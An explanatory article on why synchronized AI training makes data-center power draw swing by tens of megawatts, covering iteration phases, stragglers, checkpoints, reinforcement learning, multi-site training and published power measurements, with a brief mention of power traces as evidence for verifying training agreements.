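# Power swings in data centers from synchronized AI training, and what smoothing them does to power traces as evidence

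## What are these power swings, and how did they come to notice?

Tens of thousands of computer chips work in sync to train a large AI model, so the data center's electricity use rises and falls with their activity. A power swing is one such rise or fall in the power drawn by an entire training job or facility. At large sites, power can swing by tens of megawatts in less than a second. Swings of that size can strain the data center's equipment and the power grid.

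The best-known early description of these swings is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical account of how Meta built a family of language models, which its Llama team published in July 2024. Meta trained the largest of them on up to 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, which are sold for AI work. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The team wrote that tens of thousands of GPUs may raise or lower their power use at the same time, which can cause instant fluctuations across the data center "on the order of tens of megawatts", enough to stretch the limits of the grid. It expected the problem to continue with larger models.

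Meta gave several causes for the swings. All the GPUs may be waiting for a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state from which the run can restart) or for a collective communication (an exchange of results among all the chips). The whole job may also be starting up or shutting down, which happened often. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days, between eight and nine a day. Because the training was synchronous, all the chips had to finish a step and exchange results before any could start the next, so a single failed GPU could force the entire job to restart.

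Sources disagree on how long a checkpoint idles the chips. Uptime Intelligence's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes drops that last tens of seconds, while *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) puts a typical checkpoint at a few milliseconds. Meta's storage figures are consistent with a long pause. At its upper figure of 4 gigabytes per GPU, 16,384 GPUs would have about 65 terabytes to save, which would take 33 seconds at the storage system's sustained 2 terabytes per second. The pause is shorter if the chips can resume work while the data is saved in the background, so the two accounts may describe different software.

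### Checking the figure

A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second, and a megawatt (MW) is a million watts. A megawatt-hour is the amount of energy that a steady draw of 1 MW uses in an hour. A brief power swing can be large in megawatts but involve little energy. A 30 MW dip that lasts 0.3 seconds involves only 2.5 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a kitchen oven uses in an hour and too little to notice on an electricity bill. The grid still has to balance the full 30 MW, because supply and demand must match from one fraction of a second to the next.

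Meta gave no power trace (a record of power draw over time) with its remark, but arithmetic provides a fair check. Each H100 had a thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power its maker rates it to draw, of 700 watts, so the job's 16,384 chips would draw 11.5 MW at that rating. They filled 2,048 servers, each holding eight of the chips along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Meta designed its own server, but as a stand-in, NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 server has a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), which would make 20.9 MW for the job. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, gives a closer estimate. It lists a budget of 17.7 kW for a rack of 16 H100s, or 18.1 MW for the whole job.

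Working servers draw less power than their rating. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues metered one eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory for *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024). The server drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model and 1.86 kW when idle, and it never drew more than about 8.5 kW, even in a stress test. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), which uses data from two facilities, reports a similar highest average of 7.79 kW.

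| Basis | kW per eight-GPU server | MW for 2,048 servers |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone, at 700 W each | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| Maximum rating, NVIDIA | 10.2 | 20.9 |
| Rack budget, Ardestani and colleagues | 8.85 | 18.1 |
| Measured in training, Latif and colleagues | 7.92 | 16.2 |
| Measured idle, Latif and colleagues | 1.86 | 3.8 |

If every server in the job went from training to idle at once, the power draw would fall by about 12 MW, the difference between the last two rows. A 30% dip, a common assumption for the pause within each training step, would be only 5 MW. A swing of tens of megawatts therefore requires nearly the whole job to stop or start, or every chip to drop to idle while waiting on communication. Even then, the measured figures give a swing only just at the bottom of Meta's range.

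Differences in what is counted may explain some of the remaining gap. Network equipment and cooling add to the total, and the Llama job used only up to two thirds of the 24,576 GPUs in Meta's cluster. By the same measurements, a full stop of the whole cluster would cause a swing of nearly 19 MW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the cluster's capacity at 30 MW, which is about what NVIDIA's server rating implies. "Tens of megawatts" is probably best read as an order of magnitude for the worst events at that site, not as the size of the swing at every step.

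### From the grid to the chip

Electricity passes through several layers of equipment before it reaches a GPU. The 150 MW Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues describe has five buildings of around 30 MW each and holds about 83,000 GPUs of a later NVIDIA type, the GB200. Transformers lower the voltage of the incoming supply. Main switchboards, each with a capacity of about 3 MW, divide it among smaller switchboards, which feed panels of just under 200 kW. The panels feed the racks, which are cabinets of servers. A rack with 36 GB200s has a power budget of about 50 kW, and more than 70% of that typically goes to the GPUs. Power supply units in the rack convert alternating current to direct current, and converters beside the chips lower the voltage again.

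*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of the models engineers use for data centers, separates four points where a power trace can be measured: the computing workload, the rack or server, the main switchboard, and the connection to the grid. A facility meter sits on the supply of a whole building or site and records the total power drawn by everything behind it. The facility operator runs the data center, while the grid operator runs the power system on the other side of the connection.

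The facility's total power swings much more when its servers vary together than when they vary independently. Suppose each of 2,048 servers fluctuates by 2 kW. If they do so independently, most of the fluctuations cancel, and the total fluctuation grows only with the square root of the number of servers, to about 90 kW. If they move in step, the facility swings by 4.1 MW. Drawing on experience at Google, Gan and Ranganathan (2025), in *Balance of power*, similarly contrast traditional data centers, which run tens of thousands of jobs with unrelated power profiles, with AI clusters, where one or a few training jobs can dominate the entire cluster.

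### Training and inference

Training produces a model by running through data in a long series of nearly identical steps, called iterations, and adjusting the model after each one. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both can keep the same kind of GPU busy, but they draw power differently.

In *POLCA*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) recorded GPU power during inference every tenth of a second. Each request began with a spike, usually shorter than a second, while the model processed the prompt, followed by a longer, steadier stretch at lower power while it produced the answer. Requests arrive at different times, so the spikes on different servers did not line up. The effect was visible in Microsoft's production clusters, where inference never used more than about 80% of the power set aside for it, while training clusters came within about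 10% of the limit because their peaks coincided.

Uptime Intelligence states without qualification that inference does not create similar electrical patterns. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that training is a much harder case, but they point out that some companies now spread a single model across many servers to answer large numbers of users at once, and that this kind of inference starts to resemble training. Training and inference therefore tend strongly to differ, but the difference may shrink as inference systems grow.

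### Frequency and the example job

Frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). A training run that completes one iteration every two seconds has a cadence of 0.5 Hz. This is the rate at which the site's power draw rises and falls, which is slower than, and separate from, the 50 or 60 Hz oscillation of the grid's alternating current.

The calculations from here on use an imaginary training run, called the example job. It completes one iteration per second, so its cadence is 1 Hz. In each iteration it draws 100 MW for 0.7 seconds while the chips compute, and 70 MW for 0.3 seconds while they mostly exchange results. Its power swing is therefore 30 MW, and its average draw is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91 MW. It would need about 100,000 H100s at the power consumption that Latif and colleagues measured.

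The job is an illustration, but its proportions follow published ranges. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, used monitoring reports and chip measurements to model training loads with a cadence between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, a computing phase that fills 55 to 80% of each cycle, and an average drop of 30% between computing phases. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) uses slower square waves, at 0.05 to 1 Hz, also of tens of megawatts. A 30% drop may be mild, since Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, report that a GPU's draw can fall close to its idle level during communication. A 100 MW load is also no longer large, since *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts current training campuses at 300 to 10,000 MW.

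A regular cycle leaves a distinctive mark when an analyst sorts a power trace by frequency. Any repeating signal equals a constant plus a set of smooth sine waves, one at the cadence itself and the others at whole-number multiples of it. For the example job the constant is the average of 91 MW, and the wave at *n* hertz has the amplitude

(2 × 30 MW / π*n*) × |sin(0.7π*n*)|

which gives 15.5 MW at 1 Hz, 9.1 MW at 2 Hz and 2.0 MW at 3 Hz. The wave at 1 Hz therefore takes the load 15.5 MW above its average and 15.5 MW below it once a second. On a plot of strength against frequency these waves appear as narrow peaks, called spectral lines, with nothing between them. The unrelated jobs of an ordinary data center share no common period, and their variation spreads thinly over the whole plot.

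Actual training is less regular than a perfect square wave. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) models the load as strictly regular, with iterations of equal length, but Ko and Zhu let the cadence vary between iterations with a standard deviation of 10% and add random noise to the power level. Such variation broadens a spectral line and lowers its peak, but usually doesn't erase it, because a run repeats its cycle so many times. The example job goes through 3,600 iterations in an hour.

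### From an engineering nuisance to a grid alert

According to Uptime Intelligence, the data center industry first noticed the swings in 2023, when the first truly large training clusters came online. In August 2023 Patel and colleagues described "massive and coordinated power peaks" in Microsoft's training clusters. Meta's remark followed in July 2024, and in February 2025 Gan and Ranganathan reported that Google's clusters also swung by tens of megawatts, as often as every few seconds and for weeks or months on end. Yet in June 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that the issue had caught the leading AI labs by surprise. Two months later Choukse and colleagues, dozens of engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, published power readings from a large production job and a set of remedies. On 4 May 2026 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued an alert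 at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*.

The swings also interest people who want to verify agreements on AI. A limit on training is of little use unless an outside verifier can check what a data center is doing without trusting the company that runs it. Synchronous training produces a regular cycle in power draw that a meter outside the chips might detect, but measures that steady the load for the grid also weaken that cycle.

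## Why do thousands of GPUs rise and fall together?

Power falls across a whole synchronous training job at once because all its chips stop computing and start exchanging results at nearly the same moment.

### One iteration, step by step

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. The simplest way to divide the work of training among chips is data parallelism, in which every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own portion of a batch of text.

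An iteration begins with the forward pass, in which each chip runs its text through the layers, produces predictions and calculates how wrong they are. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, so the chip draws close to its TDP.

In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers to calculate a gradient, a list that shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Power stays high but varies. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of individual GPUs about ten times a second during nearly 1,800 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The forward pass produced a short burst of high power, and the backward pass produced a longer stretch with more variation. The backward pass takes longer because a typical layer needs two matrix multiplications there and only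 one in the forward pass. The main runs used only four GPUs, and the chips' own sensors blur changes faster than a tenth of a second, so these traces show the order of events more reliably than the height of the peaks.

At this point each chip has a gradient for its own text only. In the all-reduce, the chips add up their gradients over the network until each holds the same total. Meanwhile, the arithmetic units have little to do, and power can fall close to its idle level. Choukse and colleagues attribute the drop to the end of the computation rather than the start of the communication, so power falls whenever a chip has nothing to compute, whatever it is waiting for.

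Finally, each chip uses the total to update its copy of the model. The copies were identical at the start of the iteration and receive the same total, so they stay identical. The update moves a lot of data but needs little arithmetic, so it probably draws less power than the two passes, although Wang and colleagues do not separate it from the handling of the gradients. The next forward pass raises the chip's power back towards its TDP.

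*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives a formula for the swing this cycle causes:

ΔP = N × (P_TDP − P_idle) / η

Here N is the number of chips and η is the share of the incoming power that reaches them. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop for an H100 at about 80%, or 560 of its 700 watts. For 50,000 H100s, the formula gives 28 MW with no losses and 31 MW with losses of 10%. This is close to an upper limit because every chip goes from its full rated power to idle. The example job has a much smaller dip, of 30%.

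*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* plots the power draw of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each server's power follows a square wave, and all eight drop together at regular intervals.

### Why every chip waits for the slowest

An all-reduce produces a sum, and the sum is incomplete until the last chip has contributed. If chip *i* needs a time tᵢ to compute, the iteration lasts

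T = max(t₁, …, t_N) + t_exchange

and the slowest chip sets the pace for all of them. Small differences matter in a large job. If computing times vary randomly between chips with a standard deviation of 1%, the slowest of 10,000 chips will typically take about 4% longer than the average, and most of the others will spend nearly that long waiting.

The waiting also keeps the chips synchronized, so they don't need a central clock. If two chips ran one-second iterations without exchanging results, and one was 0.1% faster, they would be half a cycle apart after 500 iterations, a little over eight minutes. An all-reduce in every iteration realigns them, so the difference never builds up.

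Engineers call the slow chips stragglers. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how long each would have taken if comparable operations had all run at the same speed. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. This often happened because engineers had divided the model's layers unevenly, some chips had received longer texts than others, or a program had paused to clear its memory. Broken hardware was rarely the cause.

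A straggler, or slow chip, makes the power swings less frequent, but the chips stay synchronized. If one chip in the example job takes 10% longer to compute, the others still finish after 0.7 seconds, then wait another 0.07 seconds at low power. Each iteration now lasts 1.07 seconds, so the frequency falls to 0.93 Hz. The average draw falls from 91 to about 90 MW, but the swing remains 30 MW.

### Checkpoints, failures, starts and stops

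Slower events interrupt this cycle. While a job saves a checkpoint, computation largely stops, and in the traces of Wang and colleagues power drops to a plateau near the level of an idle GPU. Reported pauses range from milliseconds to tens of seconds. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) simulates a large training center where checkpoints cut the load by 47 to 62 MW.

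When a chip fails, the others wait at the next all-reduce for its missing contribution. Once software detects the fault, the job either restarts from its last checkpoint or continues with fewer chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) assumes in its simulations that such a reconfiguration takes tens of seconds. Almost the whole job is idle in the meantime. The example job's power would fall from 100 MW to about 23 MW, based on server measurements by Latif and colleagues.

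Jensen and colleagues write that checkpoints, restarts and faults together occur every few minutes. The time between failures alone depends on the size of the job. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one per 1,900 chip-days. At the same rate, the 100,000-chip example job would be interrupted about every 27 minutes.

A job reaches full power in stages. Wang and colleagues found that power levels off twice before the first iteration, first while the programs start and then while they prepare the chips. According to *From Barrier to Bridge*, power can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when thousands of chips start together, enter or leave a checkpoint, or recover from a fault.

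| Event | How often | How long power stays low | How far it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | Every iteration | 0.3 s in the example job | 30% in the example job, up to about 80% |
| Checkpoint | Minutes apart or more | Milliseconds to tens of seconds | Near the level of a GPU without work |
| Failure and restart | About every 3 hours at 16,384 chips, 27 minutes at 100,000 | Tens of seconds or more | About three quarters |
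| End of a job | Once per run | Until the next job starts | About three quarters |

### How the swings add up

If 10,000 chips each alternate between two power levels 200 watts apart, and they do so in step, their total power draw swings by 10,000 × 200 watts, or 2 MW.

If each chip instead alternates at its own random times, spending half its time at each level, its power has a standard deviation of 100 watts. Because the variances of independent fluctuations add, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of chips. For 10,000 chips, it is √10,000 × 100 watts, or 10 kilowatts. The total typically moves between 10 kilowatts below its average and 10 kilowatts above, a swing of about 0.02 MW. The swing is a hundred times larger when the chips are synchronized, even though they do the same amount of work.

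Partial synchrony is enough to cause most of the trouble. If σ is the standard deviation of one chip's power and ρ the correlation between any two chips, the total has a standard deviation of

σ × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

A correlation of only 0.01 increases the swing of the 10,000 chips from 0.02 MW to 0.2 MW. The second term contains N squared, so in a very large group even a slight tendency to move together outweighs the independent variation.

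Separate training jobs at one site don't share an all-reduce, so their power swings should partly cancel. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) describes a possible exception. If several jobs share a limit on total power, a rise in one job's power use can slow another job's chips, which might synchronize their cycles. The analysis uses a reconstructed power pattern, so it identifies a mechanism to look for at real sites.

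### Why inference has no comparable rhythm

When GPUs serve unrelated users, their power use varies almost independently, because requests arrive at random and need answers of different lengths. Modern serving software also uses continuous batching, adding new requests and removing finished ones at every step of generation, so the mix of work on a chip keeps changing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, reason that inference therefore has no characteristic frequency, and that the combined fluctuations of separate copies of a model grow only as the square root of the number of copies. They based the form of their inference model on how serving software schedules work, but assumed the sizes of the fluctuations, so measurements at a large inference site could change these conclusions.

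Users do behave alike over longer periods, since more of them are awake at some hours than at others. *From Barrier to Bridge* compares this to air conditioning in a heat wave, when demand rises across a whole city but millions of compressors still switch on and off at different moments. Similarly, an inference site's power draw can have a strong daily cycle and almost no cycle from one second to the next.

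Large offline batches are the main exception. An operator with a million documents to summarize can keep a fixed number of requests running on each server. If the answers are of similar length, the requests start and finish together, and the next group then does the same. Wang and colleagues measured this cycle and called its length the "batch-turnover period". It is close to the average time a request takes, and power does not return to idle between groups. However, they recorded the cycle on single servers. For it to appear across a facility, the servers would have to start their groups at the same moment, and nothing like an all-reduce would resynchronize them afterwards. They should drift out of step unless a scheduler keeps releasing the work in waves.

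### What weakens the pattern

Chips can send the gradients of some layers while still computing others, so that part of the all-reduce overlaps with computation. This overlap shortens the dip but does not usually remove it, because most data-parallel jobs still have a significant synchronization step at the end of each iteration, as Choukse and colleagues note. Overlap may also raise the peaks. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) shows power spikes on AMD's MI250 chips during training of a 13-billion-parameter model. When the experimenters capped A100 chips at 100 watts, overlapping made the work up to 100% slower, which suggests that computation and communication were competing for power.

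Pipeline schedules soften the edges of the swing. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters in 126 layers, was too big for one chip. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, explain how Meta gave successive layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line, and sent each batch through in small pieces. Chips far down the line have nothing to do until the first piece arrives, and they run out of work again before the last piece has made its way back. The ratio of this idle time to computing time is

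(p − 1) / (m × v)

for *p* stations, *m* pieces and *v* separate groups of layers on each chip. With three stations, six pieces and two groups it is 2/12, or 17%. The chips are idle at different moments, so total power rises and falls in steps instead of all at once. But a large run contains many copies of the same assembly line, all on the same schedule, and the pattern still repeats once per iteration. In terms of frequency, softer edges mostly weaken the spectral lines at multiples of the cadence and have less effect on the line at the cadence itself.

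The iteration rate also varies, and Kimpson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variation. Random differences between iterations, at the 10% standard deviation that Ko and Zhu assumed, widen the example job's 1 Hz line to about 0.06 Hz (2π × 0.1² × 1 Hz) but don't move its center. Other changes last for many iterations. Lin and colleagues found that within a job affected by stragglers, most iterations were slow by a similar amount. Overheating chips, busy processors and congested network links can cut a run's speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. The daily temperature cycle changes the speed by another 1 to 2%, which would move the example job's line to between 0.98 and 0.99 Hz.

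Such drift blurs the line in a long power trace, but it does little to help the grid, because the chips slow down together and the swing in megawatts remains.

### Reinforcement learning

The four-step iteration is how pretraining works, when a model learns to predict text. Developers often follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Generating answers is a form of inference, so the work alternates between inference and training, which are very different activities.

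The effect on power depends on how the developer divides the chips between generating answers and training. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) tested three arrangements on groups of 16 to 80 NVIDIA GPUs. In the first, all the chips generate answers and then all of them train. In the second, one pool generates answers and another trains, and each waits while the other works. In the third, which is asynchronous, both pools work at the same time, and the training pool uses answers from slightly older versions of the model.

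Separate pools that take turns can produce a large swing if they differ in size. One of the tests used 8 chips for generation and 32 for training. If, for illustration, a working chip draws 600 watts and a waiting one 150, the group draws 9.6 kilowatts during generation and 20.4 during training. The energy-saving method that Sharma and colleagues propose lowers the clock speed of the waiting pool, which would reduce power further in the low phase and widen the swing.

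When the same GPUs both generate answers and train, the transition is probably less abrupt. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. Training could not start until the longest answer was complete, and the GPU that finished first sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Power should therefore fall gradually as the GPUs finish their answers one after another, then jump when they all begin training. The usual cycle of forward pass, backward pass and all-reduce should then return for a short time.

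Asynchronous reinforcement learning gives a steadier load, though not a flat one. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) estimate that during the development of Olmo 3, an open family of models, the generating GPUs drew about 600 watts each, near the rating of an H100. The training GPUs drew 130 to 220 watts because they spent about 75% of their time waiting for answers, even though the system was fully asynchronous, so they must still have worked in bursts. The cycle is slow because the answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At an assumed 50 tokens per second, one answer takes over three minutes.

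These groups all monitored GPUs rather than a building's power supply, so the swing that reinforcement learning causes across a whole facility still has to be calculated. Reinforcement learning's share of the training computation also varies. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, the final stages that included reinforcement learning took about 97,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1.1 million for the base model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* suggests that a future 10-gigawatt training run would use much of its computing for synthetic data and for generating answers for reinforcement learning.

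### Asynchronous and multi-site training

Pretraining can also do without a common all-reduce. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous methods avoid the synchronized swings but can make the model less accurate, and Lin and colleagues cite this concern as one reason few developers use them. Newer results from the Decoupled DiLoCo Team weaken that objection. Their method divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. Learners never wait for each other, and a central program merges their progress in the background. In experiments that used on the order of a thousand real chips and simulated the failures of much larger systems, the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

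The chips inside a learner still work in step, so the swings get smaller but do not disappear. If the example job is split into 16 equal learners, each swings by 30/16, or 1.9 MW. If their cycles are unrelated, the total swings by about √16 × 1.9 MW, or 7.5 MW, a quarter of the original. The learners could still line up by chance for a while if their cycles are nearly the same length. The benefit is greater when something fails, because a fault that would have stopped the whole job stops only one learner, and power drops by about 5 MW instead of 77 MW.

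Earlier versions of DiLoCo synchronized rarely but still made the learners wait for each other. If the example job's learners exchanged results once every 100 iterations, their timing could drift apart slightly between exchanges. They would then all pause together about every 100 seconds, which would add a slow rhythm to the fast one.

Spreading a job over several sites does not by itself stop its power use from rising and falling in unison. *From Barrier to Bridge* points out that the same chips spread over hundreds of sites would partly cancel each other's variation, but that applies to independent workloads. Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run links 23 sites over 4,800 kilometers of fiber and still synchronizes them after every batch. Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds of computing and less than a quarter of a second of data exchange, so power use at all 23 sites would rise and fall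 together about every five seconds. Each local connection would carry a smaller swing, but a grid serving all the sites would still have to handle the total.

Ordinary internet connections are too slow for an exchange after every batch, so training over them has to be more loosely synchronized. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models with billions of parameters by reducing how much their machines communicate. Neither Epoch AI nor the Decoupled DiLoCo Team reports power measurements, so the expected effect of these methods on power swings is inferred only from the timing of the work.

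## How large and how fast are the swings in published measurements?

The best-known recording of a large training job comes from Choukse and colleagues, who plotted a few minutes of power readings from racks of DGX H100 servers, NVIDIA's own eight-GPU machines. Power stays near TDP while the chips compute and drops close to idle while they communicate. The dips come as often as once a second and as rarely as once in tens of seconds. Most of the fluctuation energy lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which means cycles lasting from five seconds down to a third of a second. (Fluctuation energy grows with the square of a wave's amplitude, so a wave twice as high counts four times as much.)

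Jensen and colleagues reanalyzed the plot and found that the trace also repeats almost identically every 22 seconds, which puts a prominent peak in its spectrum near 1/22 Hz, or 0.045 Hz. That is well below the 0.2 to 3 Hz band, but the two findings are compatible if the largest dips are short. A dip that lasts one second and recurs every 22 seconds produces spectral lines at every multiple of 0.045 Hz, and about 60% of its fluctuation energy falls between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The 22-second cycle may be one full iteration, in which the chips work through several small batches before they update the model. If so, this job iterated much more slowly than the example job, whose cycle repeated at 1 Hz.

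The trace comes without a number of GPUs, a sampling rate or a scale in megawatts. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, complain that a normalized profile of a few minutes has limited practical use. Normalizing can also distort the depth of a dip, since an 80% fall on the plot is an 80% fall in power only if zero on the axis means zero watts. In Google's account, Gan and Ranganathan put the swings at tens of megawatts and call the ramps almost instantaneous, but they don't report the number of chips or a spectrum.

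### A formula for the load

Ko and Zhu had no public measurements from the newest data centers, so they assembled a load model from published studies of chips and grids. Iteration *i* lasts

Tᵢ = 1 / (f₀ × (1 + ξᵢ))

seconds. For a share rᵢ of that time the chips compute, and the job draws

P × (1 + Δᵢ,up + η_up)

For the rest of the iteration they synchronize, and it draws

P × (1 − Δᵢ,down + η_down)

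| Term | Meaning | Value for training | In the example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | Cadence, fixed for each run | 0.5 to 1.5 Hz | 1 Hz |
| ξᵢ | Timing error of one iteration | Standard deviation 10% | Most iterations last 0.9 to 1.1 s |
| rᵢ | Share of the iteration spent computing | 55 to 80% | 70% |
| P | Typical power while computing | Set by the size of the job | 100 MW |
| Δᵢ,up | Shift in computing power for one iteration | Average 0, standard deviation 5% | Typically up to 5 MW either way |
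| Δᵢ,down | Drop during synchronization | Average 30%, standard deviation 5% | 30 MW, typically give or take 5 MW |
| η_up, η_down | Rapid noise within a phase | Standard deviation 2 to 5% computing, 1 to 3% synchronizing | 2 to 5 MW, 1 to 3 MW |

Suppose one iteration of the example job has a timing error of +10%, a computing power 5% above normal and a drop of 35%. The iteration lasts 0.91 seconds, and the job draws 105 MW for the first 0.64 seconds and 65 MW for the remaining 0.27, a swing of 40 MW. Over many iterations the swing averages 30 MW, with a standard deviation of 7 MW if the two shifts are independent, so about one iteration in twenty has a swing outside the range from 16 to 44 MW.

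The noise term matters less at a facility meter because it represents fluctuations shorter than a millisecond, and a meter that takes tens of readings per second averages over many of them. Kimpson and colleagues therefore cut the term to 15% of its original size when they reused the model, which leaves less than 1 MW of noise in the example job.

The cadence term comes from grid monitoring reports that linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz, and the computing share comes from studies of GPU activity. The timing error has weaker support, because Ko and Zhu took it from variation in how heavily jobs use their GPUs, not from the length of iterations. They found that the resulting profiles look like public traces and match the experience of data center engineers, but they could not test the match numerically.

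### How deep is the dip?

The 30% drop is the least certain of these values. Choukse and colleagues saw GPUs fall close to idle. Jensen and colleagues write that large clusters may lose 80 to 95% of their load in fractions of a second, and give an illustrative job on 50,000 GPUs that falls from 35 to 7 MW. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* shows a square wave between 50 and 100% of rated load at 1 Hz, and cites reports of loads that vary between 10 and 100%. Ko and Zhu themselves use an 80% drop for fine-tuning, at a lower frequency of 0.3 to 0.7 Hz.

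Published swings differ partly because power is measured at different points. If GPUs take 70% of a rack's power and the rest of the rack draws constant power, an 80% drop at the GPUs is a 56% drop at the rack. If computing equipment takes 90% of the site's power, the drop at the facility meter is about 50%. However, Jensen and colleagues show an 80% drop for a whole rack, so the other equipment in that rack could have diluted the GPU drop only a little. Swings also differ because jobs vary in how much of their communication overlaps with computation.

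A 30% dip is therefore at the low end of the published range. With an 80% dip, the example job's power would swing by 80 MW in every iteration. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives a similar figure, 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100s, but calculates it from the chips' rated and idle power.

### Open measurements on smaller systems

At the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, Vercellino and colleagues recorded GPU and CPU power every 0.1 seconds on up to 16 servers with four H100s each, or 64 GPUs in total. One job fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and another trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

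In both jobs, the standard deviation of total power rose in proportion to the number of servers, increasing 8 times from 2 servers to 16. If each server's power had varied independently, the increase would have been only 2.8 times. This is direct evidence that the servers' power use rose and fell together, although only at a small scale.

The largest swings in these recordings came from a Stable Diffusion training job on 16 servers, where power moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. That is a swing of 75%, or about 560 watts per GPU. The swings occurred mainly when the job paused training to generate test images and check their quality, not when it exchanged gradients. A reader could easily mistake the swings from this periodic testing for the dip in each iteration.

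*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* covers a larger job, in which 64 eight-GPU servers trained a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model for just under an hour. The servers averaged 7.67 kW each, with a maximum of 8.45 kW and a standard deviation of 0.73 kW. The readings were about two seconds apart, too far apart to show a 1 Hz cycle, because every reading would fall at the same point in the cycle and the trace would look flat. The regular drops in the Llama runs from the same facility must be either slower events or faster ones that the sampling makes look slower.

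Readings taken too slowly to show the rhythm of power swings can still show their spread. The standard deviation in the GPT-3 run was about 10% of the mean, compared with 15% for the example job. If each reading was an instantaneous value, the dips in the GPT-3 run were either shallower than 30% or shorter than 0.3 seconds out of every second. If the meter averaged power over each two-second interval, the true spread was larger.

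The swings also depend on the type of model. When eight servers at the same facility trained an image classifier with 26 million parameters, their power stayed flat throughout the main phase. Servers training such a small model have little data to exchange, so their pauses were probably too short to show up in the measurements.

Wang and colleagues also compared chip generations in their fine-tuning runs on four GPUs. The H100 and H200 had shorter, more regular iterations than earlier GPUs and drew more power, and their power draw changed more steeply. If the same holds for large jobs, each new generation makes the swings both larger and faster.

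The longest open record is much older. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses data from an MIT cluster with 448 NVIDIA V100 chips, recorded every 0.1 seconds between March and September 2021. Many users shared the cluster, so the data show the combined load of separate jobs, not the load of one job using a whole site. Jobs longer than a day used 70% of the GPU time, and each shifted the load from when it started until it finished.

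| Source | Chips | Time between readings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choukse and colleagues | H100s, number not given | Not given | From near TDP to near idle, mostly at 0.2 to 3 Hz |
| Gan and Ranganathan | Google's own AI chips, number not given | Not given | Tens of megawatts, as often as every few seconds |
| *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* | Up to 512 H100s | About 2 s | Standard deviation of 0.73 kW around 7.67 kW per server (GPT-3) |
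| Vercellino and colleagues | Up to 64 H100s | 0.1 s | 12 to 48 kW on 16 servers (Stable Diffusion) |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 GPUs of four types | 0.1 s | Steeper changes on newer chips |
| *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* | 448 V100s | 0.1 s | Steps as unrelated jobs start and stop |

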